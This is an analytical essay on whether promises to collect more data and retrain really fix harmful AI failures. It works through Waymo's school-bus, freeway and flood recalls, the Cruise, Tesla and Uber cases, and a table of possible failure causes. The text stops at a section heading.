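# Judging whether promises of more data and retraining fix high-stakes AI failures

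## What does a promise to collect more data and retrain claim?

Most AI systems in use today get their behaviour from data. A training program adjusts a model until it reproduces the pattern in the many examples engineers give it. When such a system causes harm, or nearly does, its maker can therefore promise to collect more data and retrain it to prevent a repeat. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn, the professional networking site, added more diverse sets of names to its name-prediction algorithm after it showed gender bias. A bad guess at a name does little damage, but makers can give the same answer about driverless cars or medical software, where a failed repair may kill someone.

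### How a model learns, and what retraining changes

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Take a model that receives a camera image of a freeway ramp and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the ramp is closed. To train it, engineers gather images that people have labelled "open" or "closed". The training program runs each image through the model, measures how far the output lies from the label, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. It goes through the whole collection many times. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

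(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where x_i is an image, y_i its label, f_θ(x_i) the model's output, ℓ the penalty for a wrong output and n the number of images. The formula is an average. If a certain kind of closure appears in 10 images out of a million, those images carry one hundred-thousandth of the weight, and a model can score very well overall while getting every one of them wrong.

Retraining means fitting the model again, wholly or in part, on new or changed data to change its behaviour. Engineers can start from scratch or continue from the existing parameters with added examples, which is called fine-tuning. Either way, to get the model to stop at closed ramps, they supply more pictures of closed ramps instead of writing a rule, and the training program adjusts parameters that the model also uses for open ramps, bridges and car parks.

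Retraining is often routine maintenance. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) interviewed engineers who run machine-learning systems and found retraining schedules ranging from hourly to every few months. None of the engineers described a scientific procedure for choosing the interval; one called it "finger to the wind". A company that answers an accident with "we will retrain" may be describing something it would have done anyway. The promise adds something only if the company collects data chosen for that failure.

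### Other kinds of remedy

A maker can also fix a failure by writing a rule. One engineer told Shankar and Garcia about a model that kept failing to detect the name of Egypt's president because people spell it in so many ways. Retraining would have meant relabelling the training data. The engineer instead added a few lines of code that looked for strings similar to the name. Such a rule works immediately and disturbs little else, because it acts only where its condition applies. However, it covers only the cases its writer foresaw. Rules also accumulate, and another engineer thought it too risky to remove old filters even after the underlying models had improved.

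Other remedies leave the model's parameters as they are. The maker can narrow the operating limits, meaning the places, times and conditions in which the system may run. It can change what people do around the system, such as by training staff or having a person check each output. It can also withdraw the system, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats retraining, alerting a human and going back to an earlier version as three separate responses to a model whose performance has declined. Several of the engineers in the interview study kept older or simpler models ready to switch to.

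In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) document an even wider range of responses. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract responses from 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, of which about 6,900 mentioned some response. They sorted the responses using a list of safety measures that other researchers had compiled from published frameworks, but they had to add categories. Of the 23,994 labels they assigned, 9,629 (40%) fell into the new categories, which include restrictions on features, limits on use, court action and denial of responsibility. None of the 32 categories in the extended list is model retraining, so this collection cannot show how common retraining is.

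Public statements seldom make clear whether a fix involves retraining. In June 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, recalled nearly 4,000 cars after more than a dozen incidents in which its cars had entered closed freeway construction zones. Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, describes the response as a software update and a pause in freeway service. The pause is a clear change to where the cars operate, but "software update" could mean a retrained model, a new rule, a corrected map or all of these. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), Waymo's spokesperson said that the company had "identified an area of improvement", a phrase that could describe any of these changes. Reporters sometimes supply the missing explanation themselves. When Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car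 subsidiary, recalled its fleet a month later because a car had driven into a smoke-covered fire scene, Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire Scene*, began the story with "The robots continue to learn". Under US law, a recall commits the maker to remedying a safety defect, but the remedy need not involve any learning.

### Five claims in one promise

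Even if the maker plainly promises to collect data and retrain, doing so will prevent a repeat of the failure only if five things are true.

1. Missing data caused the failure. The training examples lacked cases of this kind, contained too few of them or had them mislabelled.
2. The maker can obtain the data it needs, with correct labels. This can be slow: one engineer in the interview study spoke of two to three years' work on a process for labelling live data by hand.
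3. Training on the new data changes the behaviour that did the harm. A model may see the added examples and still get the next such case wrong.
4. Nothing else gets worse. Because retraining moves shared parameters, an update can bring a regression, a new or returning failure somewhere the engineers weren't looking.
5. The improvement lasts in real use. Roads, patients and users differ from the collected examples and keep changing, a problem known as distribution shift. The next section follows Waymo's cars and stopped school buses, where this was the point in dispute.

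Sometimes all five are plausible. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer whose speech-recognition product was meant for children in several rural areas. The developer worked with local organisations to record more accents and fine-tuned the model on the recordings. The missing accents were easy to identify, and the developer could get recordings of them. Poor recognition of an accent also shows up in daily use, so a team can quickly find out whether the fine-tuning worked.

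In October 2025 an AI gun detector at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student who was holding a bag of Doritos. According to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, school officials looked at the footage, recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Police came anyway, and four students allege in a lawsuit that officers handcuffed and searched them. The state's inspector general for education later found that the school had failed in how it delegated authority and that the principal had apparently never been trained on the tool.

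The detector's maker could have promised to retrain on thousands of pictures of snack bags, which it could have found easily. The retrained model might have stopped confusing snack bags with guns, without getting worse at anything else, and kept the improvement for years. The next false alarm, perhaps over an umbrella, would still have sent armed officers to a school that had already called them off. Missing data may explain the alert, but it doesn't explain why the cancellation failed, so retraining wouldn't have fixed that failure even if the promise was right about everything else.

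More data also may not fix a failure caused by a bug in the training code. An engineer told Shankar and Garcia that someone had swapped two variables when changing a training procedure. Training accuracy stayed high, and the team found the mistake only because a colleague happened to read the code closely. Any extra data would have gone through the same faulty step.

A repair can sound convincing at every step and still have close to even odds of working, because small doubts about each claim compound. If each of the five claims has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the whole promise holds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 80% each, the probability is about 33%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

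### How often makers respond this way

No study has counted promises to collect data and retrain. The nearest figure comes from Xiao and colleagues, who examined all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public record of incidents involving AI and automation. They read a sample of 200 incidents to draw up a list of response types, then had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, apply the list to the whole set. They found "design and development changes" in 112 incidents (10.57%). AI companies initiated the changes in 109 of these.

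That category is broader than retraining and covers any technical change meant to prevent a recurrence, including new safeguards and changes to how a company develops its product. It may also miss many cases, because the repository draws on news coverage and companies can retrain without telling anyone. When the researchers checked the language model's coding against human coders on 200 incidents, it got the type of response right 87% of the time. It is therefore fair to read the result as one in ten and give little weight to the decimals.

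The party responsible for the harm made a public statement in 541 incidents (51%). AI companies made statements in 489 incidents, more than four times as often as they changed a design. These counts include promises to improve along with apologies and denials. The remedy that follows can also differ from the one promised. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline promised to update the system, but Popchanovska and colleagues report that the airline suspended the chatbot instead.

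When companies do respond to AI failures, they mostly give little detail. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection built from media reports. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports from 48 incidents as responses, but the researchers judged only five to be official, proactive statements from a developer or deployer. (The paper gives the total once as 64 and once as 163, but the larger number fits its statement that 97% of the tagged reports did not qualify.) The official responses expressed an intention to learn and improve, but none explained what the company was learning or would do differently. Microsoft promised to "iterate" in its statement about Tay, which had posted racist and antisemitic messages within a day of its launch. Microsoft permanently shut Tay down after what Xiao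 and colleagues describe as several attempts at repair.

Both studies use records that favour surprising stories, and almost all the reports in the AI Incident Database are in English. Both studies are also small compared with the records now available. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) identified 2,872 incidents in the two databases combined, from 2016 to early September 2026, and another 6,129 in a monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the OECD monitor can split one incident over several entries, so the larger number may be too high.

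Developers' own accounts show where the habit of promising more data and retraining comes from. Gao and colleagues interviewed 16 developers who build products on ready-made models and surveyed 86 more. They asked how often developers took various steps against AI failures, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority). Ensuring dataset quality scored highest, at 3.25. Repeatedly refining the model, which includes retraining, scored 3.04. Collecting user feedback about failures scored lowest, at 2.86, and about one respondent in eight never did it. The differences are small, fewer than a tenth of those surveyed described a safety-critical system, and the questions were about ordinary development, not the aftermath of an accident. Still, the low ranking of user feedback is a problem for anyone relying on a promised repair, because user reports are one of the main ways to learn whether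 it worked.

### Why high stakes raise the standard of proof

Trying a fix and seeing whether it works is a reasonable policy for a name-prediction feature, because if the fix fails, some people get another wrong suggestion and the company tries again. The policy is harder to justify when a failure would do more harm. Let p be the probability that the repair has failed, H the harm a failed repair would do, and B the benefit of returning the system to service now instead of after more testing. On a plain cost-benefit view, an early return makes sense only if pH is less than B, so p must be below B/H. If the harm is ten times the benefit, p must be below 10%. If it is ten thousand times the benefit, p must be below one in ten thousand. Many of the harms at issue, such as death or months in jail, also can't be undone by a later and better update.

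Delay also does harm, and B can be large. If a driverless car crashes less often than human drivers do, keeping it off the road puts its passengers back into more dangerous cars. Some failures also appear only in use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology" and held up American aviation as the model for learning from them, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). Aviation does learn from accidents, but Richards and colleagues note that its specialist teams investigate them and publish detailed findings, while most entries in the AI Incident Database have no such report, so outsiders have to rely on the maker's explanation of why the system failed.

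The formula also weighs a benefit that goes largely to the company and its customers against a harm that may fall on somebody else. In 39% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, the people harmed included members of the public going about ordinary life in ways they couldn't opt out of, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. They had not agreed to help test a repair. A road worker behind a row of cones can't weigh the risk and decline it, as a customer offered a trial version can. This is a reason to prefer remedies that make the maker bear the consequences of uncertainty while the evidence comes in. An inadequate update only loses Waymo fares while its cars stay off the freeway, but it could kill a road worker once they return.

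## What happened after driverless-car makers said a failure was fixed?

US law requires a vehicle maker that finds a safety defect to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, and to describe the remedy. NHTSA publishes the reports, so outsiders can compare the date of a repair with the dates of later failures. There is no such record for most other AI products. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company had updated its whole fleet, and they drove into closed freeway lanes again a few months after an update meant to keep them out.

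### How Waymo's cars began passing school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side, is extended, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then steered around the front of it and drove off down the other side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), based on that single incident, which its staff had learned of from the media. The investigators noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and thought there had very likely been other incidents.

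The school district in Austin, Texas, had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That autumn, the cameras repeatedly recorded Waymo cars driving past the buses.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the failure to features that keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, installed on most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users are about to do. After that, a car waiting at a stopped school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way while the stop arm was still out. The features were older than the release, and Waymo says they had not caused this behaviour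 before they used the new predictions, so the release had caused a regression.

Waymo did not say whether the August change involved retraining. It may have, because driverless-car companies commonly use learned models to make such predictions. But the fix sounds more like a change of priorities, because the repaired software puts staying stopped for a bus with its signals on ahead of getting out of another vehicle's way.

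Waymo's staff noticed the problem early, when their monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. That day a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In October engineers looked into a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release, so Waymo installed the fix as an urgent update, or hotfix, in stages across the fleet from 5 to 17 November.

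### What the Austin cameras recorded after the fix

On 5 November, when installation of the updates was only beginning, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district. The district's lawyers took the letter as an assurance that the updates were already in place. Their reply of 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five had happened since Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

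The five violations are weaker evidence against the hotfix than the district's lawyers suggested. Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November, so some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. The violations are better evidence against Waymo's assurance, because anyone who read its letter as the district did would not have expected some cars to go unrepaired for another twelve days.

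Later violations are harder to explain this way. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. The district's count was 24 by mid-January, and in early March The Texas Tribune reported 25 tickets since August.

NHTSA had meanwhile begun to press Waymo. On 24 November, the head of the agency's defects office emailed to ask whether the company had stopped driving during the hours the district named, whether it had a software fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo kept driving, and a district police official told FOX 7 Austin that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).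 On 5 December, Waymo announced a recall and said its updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). It again refused to suspend service around the schools (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but included no new repair. The remedy Waymo described to NHTSA on 10 December was the November hotfix, which every affected car already had. The filing documents only one attempted fix, although critics have counted the hotfix and the recall as two failed attempts.

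### The December data collection

In early December the district helped Waymo collect more data. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, offered Waymo his buses and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars to the four-hour session, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that his staff did everything Waymo asked, but that Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterward.

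Waymo described the session to an Austin television station as a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". The data targeted the failure, as data for a promised retraining should. But the later violations don't show that training on it failed, because Waymo has not said whether it trained a model on the recordings or when it deployed such a model. Seven buses in a parking lot are also a small sample of what the cars encounter on the road. Engineers can vary the make of bus and the pattern of lights there, but they would find it harder to stage a bus half hidden behind a truck, or one across four lanes of rush-hour traffic.

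The session also fits poorly with the cause Waymo had reported. If its cars recognised the buses correctly and drove off to avoid blocking them, pictures of flashing lights would help little. Collecting the pictures makes sense if some cars were also failing to recognise the signals.

There is some evidence that they were. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, compared Waymo's explanation with the published videos. Waymo had described cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then set off again, but Koopman found that many of the cars had not visibly stopped or even slowed. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars hadn't stopped. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, the last of them on 14 November, but had received 20 by the start of December, so the others may have had another cause. Schools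 in Atlanta counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), though Reuters later gave the figure as six. If any of the nine happened before the August release, that release can't have caused it.

Koopman suspects that Waymo has moved to "end-to-end" machine learning, in which one trained system performs most of the steps from camera images to driving decisions. He expects such systems to handle ordinary driving well but to be hard to correct in unusual cases. He acknowledges that this is speculation, and the recall report neither confirms nor rules it out.

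### A wrong answer from a remote agent

The best-documented violation after the hotfix happened on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal body that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it from video in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped on a four-lane Austin street to pick up students, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus.

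The car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance. A fourth human driver passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The car stopped and waited, as the hotfix was meant to ensure, and moved only after a person gave it wrong information, so this failure differed from the one in Waymo's recall report. More training data might make the software reliable enough to recognise the signals without help, which would be useful because it evidently still needed help in good light two months after the fix. But the system also depends on people's answers in hard cases, and retraining the model doesn't make those answers more accurate. Waymo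 could train its agents better or show them a clearer picture. It could also add a rule that no remote answer can send a car past an extended stop arm. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it is also examining an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

By January, the record pointed to at least two, and probably three, reasons a Waymo car might pass a stopped school bus: misjudging that it was in the way, failing to recognise the signals, and getting bad advice. These failures look alike from the outside. A maker can fix one completely and still see incidents continue because of the others.

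### Should Waymo have stopped driving at bus times?

Waymo defended itself by citing its overall safety record. It told the Austin station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, and stressed to NHTSA that the school-bus defect had caused no collisions. Human drivers also pass school buses often, and the district records a little over 7,000 violations a year.

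Koopman answers that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, and that a good average doesn't excuse a clear failure in one of them. He also calculates that 24 violations among about 200 Waymo cars in Austin is a rate of 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a robotaxi drives all day and meets far more buses than a commuter's car does. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a bus, but nobody has published that figure.

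His point about repeat offences is stronger. About 98% of the drivers the district ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. A fine doesn't change how a Waymo car behaves, and every car that runs the same software has the same fault until engineers alter it. "The Waymos were not learning," Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune.

The district's proposal would have suspended Waymo's service for just over eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. But Waymo could have set narrower limits. Koopman points out that school districts publish their bus stops with estimated times, and that Austin's district had used a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo could have kept its cars off those streets at those times. It could also have made them treat every stopped school bus as loading children, whatever its lights appeared to show.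 Either measure would have reduced the danger even before Waymo worked out why the cars were failing.

### NHTSA reopens the question

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, somewhat fewer than the recall. Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI failures, summarised the filing in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of which happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said it had finished the repair. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will examine both the remedy and the causes of the incidents that followed it.

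Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Both statements can be true. Most of the incidents could have happened between late November and March, with few or none afterwards. The period after the repair was also about four times as long as the one between the August release and the repair, so a majority could fall in it even if the cars were failing less often. (A later section works through the statistics.)

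Waymo's figure also has gaps. Schools are closed for much of the summer, so there are few buses to pass. A citation also depends on someone recording the violation, and not every district has cameras on its buses. Knowing how often the cars met a stopped school bus would settle the matter. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each car in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December. It also asked for Waymo's tests, its relevant software changes and its rules for when remote staff may let a car proceed. None of the encounter figures are public, and the agency withheld even the total number of incidents as confidential in its summary of the new query.

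If the violations did stop in March, the November hotfix was probably not the only reason, because every car had it by 17 November and the violations continued after that. Waymo must have changed something else or been lucky. It might have retrained a model on the December recordings, or given its remote agents new instructions. Waymo has not said which, so its apparent success is not yet evidence that collecting data worked.

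### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones followed incidents in April and May. The Washington Times (2026), citing the recall filing, reported that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs and into work zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. A company safety committee began reviewing those events on 20 April, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*. The cars kept using freeways, and on 18 May seven of them drove between the cones closing a lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo then took its cars off freeways, and on 8 June it decided on a recall.

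Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the failure to cars giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, not recognising the construction zone, or both. Training on more pictures of cones and signs may help a car recognise a construction zone, but if the car recognises the zone and drives in anyway to avoid another danger, engineers have to change how the software weighs the two dangers.

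NHTSA's acknowledgement of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), lists 3,871 affected vehicles and describes the remedy as still under development. But Waymo had apparently begun installing it on 16 June, according to a copy of the agency's recall data, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The new software was supposed to detect construction zones and keep the cars out of them.

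Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake highway police who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and citing repeated incursions that earlier corrective measures had not stopped. Waymo, which described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", then withdrew from freeways everywhere.

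*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites new recall documents in which Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. So cars were entering closed lanes four days after the Burlingame incursion, while Waymo was still running its freeway service. There were 11 incidents in 40 days in the autumn, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. Waymo may have counted the two sets differently, and the cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, in which case the rate per mile fell. But if the June update had worked as Waymo told NHTSA it would, there should have been almost no incidents in the autumn.

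Nobody outside Waymo knows why the fix fell short. One possible reason is that road crews and police close lanes in many ways, such as with signs at a ramp in Phoenix, a line of cones in the Bay Area or a police car weaving across the road. An update that teaches a model to recognise the closures that caused the last recall may not prepare it for other kinds.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Some reports gave 3,871, which is the June figure. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. It has no final remedy yet, and for now the cars stay off freeways. The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. Waymo had installed an update for that problem before it filed. As with the school-bus hotfix in December 2025, Waymo says the repair is in place, and outsiders have little evidence either way.

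### Flooded roads

Waymo handled another failure that spring differently. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its whole fleet from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. Four days later, it decided on a recall covering 3,791 vehicles.

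The software had already detected the water, and the fault was in how the car responded, so it isn't clear that more pictures of floods would have prevented this. The fault was also old, though it appeared only when a car met a certain kind of flood. Waymo traced the school-bus problem to a single release, but the flood recall covers all its driverless software back to March 2022.

Waymo's restriction took hours, while the school-bus hotfix took eight weeks from the first known event to the last updated car. A restriction also requires much less understanding of the cause. But this one depends on Waymo predicting where floods will happen, so it would miss a flood from a burst water main on a dry day, and it leaves the car's behaviour unchanged. Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim measure, but marked the final remedy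 section of the report "Remedy Not Supplied" and told the company to file an amended version.

Waymo was quicker to restrict its cars over floods than over school buses or construction zones, perhaps partly because of cost. Keeping cars off a few fast roads in heavy rain loses little business compared with suspending service for eight hours of every school day.

### Cruise's recall

Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, made a repair that never got a real test. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars that November and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after such a crash.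 It estimated that without the change a similar event might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The whole fleet had driven only about five million miles without a driver. California had suspended Cruise's permits before the recall, and the company had not resumed driverless passenger service when General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. No Cruise car dragged anyone again, but the fleet would probably have had to drive for years before that was evidence that the repair worked.

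### Tesla: one repair in doubt and two closed investigations

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises, so a failure can come from the software, the driver's inattention or both. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because NHTSA had found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was mainly more prominent alerts and stricter checks on the driver, and didn't depend on collecting data or teaching the software to recognise more obstacles. The recall therefore can't show whether retraining works, but it does show how NHTSA judges a repair.

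In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, after identifying 20 crashes involving cars that already had the remedy and testing repaired cars itself. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily switch it off again. The crash count alone would prove little, because two million cars will have some crashes however good the alerts are, and an alert can't prevent a crash that an attentive driver would also have had. The tests are more informative because they examine the mechanism. A tester can look away from the road and see whether the car responds, without waiting for somebody to be hurt. NHTSA could test a Waymo car similarly by putting it in front of a school bus that has its signals on.

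In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about cars braking suddenly for no visible reason. The agency closed it in July 2026, after complaints had fallen. Falling complaints are better evidence of a fix than Waymo's lack of citations, because a driver whose car brakes hard on an empty highway notices every time and can report it, whereas a driverless car that passes a school bus may have nobody on board. The fault also had many chances to reappear, since the investigation covered so many cars and lasted more than four years.

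Complaints can fall for other reasons, though. Owners may get used to the fault, stop using the feature or sell the car, and people who have complained once may not bother again. To rule these out, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars braked without cause per mile of assisted driving, which Tesla could work out from its own logs. Tesla also changed its driving software many times over those years, so even if the cars did improve, the complaint record can't show whether new training data was responsible.

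NHTSA has also closed its investigation of Smart Summon, a feature that moves a parked Tesla to its owner with nobody inside. The agency opened the investigation in January 2025, covering about 2.6 million cars, after reports of collisions with posts and parked vehicles. Cars using the feature move slowly, usually in parking lots, so a failed repair is more likely to cause minor damage than to kill someone, and the agency could reasonably accept less proof that a repair worked.

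## How can one tell whether missing data caused the failure?

Failures that look alike from outside can have different causes, as Waymo's school-bus violations showed, and more data may help with only some of them. A developer that blames missing data therefore has to show through testing that it caused the failure.

Companies that use models for ordinary business have the same difficulty. They often monitor a model's data for unusual changes, but a software fault, bad data and a real change in customers' behaviour can all set off the same alarm, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*. Retraining may suit a real change in behaviour, but after a software fault it would fit the model to faulty data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that redefining the outcome can also change a model's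 measured performance, even when the model stays the same.

### Six possible causes

A model may fail because it had too few examples of a situation, or because it had plenty of examples with wrong labels or labels for the wrong thing. One hospital algorithm, for example, used patients' past costs as a measure of how ill they were. Police records have a similar flaw because they partly reflect where officers patrol. More examples from the same source would repeat the mistake.

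Even with correct labels, a model can learn to rely on a misleading cue. Some X-ray models, for example, relied on signs of which hospital had taken the picture. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink did predict cancer in the training pictures, so more pictures of that kind would have strengthened the model's reliance on it. Pictures of harmless lesions with ink, and of cancers without it, could have weakened that reliance.

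The cause can also lie outside the training data. The rules for choosing an action may conflict, as they may have when a Waymo car detected deep water and drove into it. The sensors may have missed something essential, such as a child behind a parked truck. Or a person may have made the mistake, as the remote agent in Austin did.

| Cause | Would more data of the same kind help? | Test that could reveal it |
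|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of the situation | Yes, if the maker can get enough | Retrain with and without the new examples; plot error against their number |
| Wrong labels or wrong target | No | Have experts relabel a sample; trace wrong outputs to influential training examples |
| Misleading cue | Seldom | Add or remove the cue and leave the rest of the input unchanged |
| Conflicting priorities | No | Give the decision stage correct information and see whether it still chooses badly |
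| Information the sensors missed | No | Ask whether a person could have decided correctly from the same inputs |
| Human or organisational error | No | Replay the incident with the person acting correctly; examine staffing and procedures |

Several of these causes can contribute to one accident, and removing any of them may be enough to prevent it.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the Volvo SUV's experimental driving system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

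The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second at that point, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if that would only soften a crash. The car hit her at 39 mph.

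The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so Uber could have promised to collect more pictures of people pushing bicycles. That might have helped, because if the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted her crossing from her speed and direction. But Uber's designers had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian. They hardly needed more data to learn that people do this, since Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators routinely met jaywalkers.

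A more direct test of the cause is to replay the incident with one component changed. Engineers rebuild the scene from recorded positions and speeds and check that the original system fails again. They then replace one part and see whether the crash still happens. Volvo simulated the Uber crash with its own emergency braking switched on. Uber had disabled that braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere. Volvo tried 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

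Volvo was testing its own product and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a similar test on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot. The safeguard was already in the car and would have needed no new training data from Uber.

Uber also replayed the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This result is weaker evidence about the cause, because Uber had changed several things at once. The software now allowed for jaywalking, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber may also have retrained the part that classified her. It would have had to put the old parts back one at a time to find out which changes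 mattered.

### Could a person have decided correctly?

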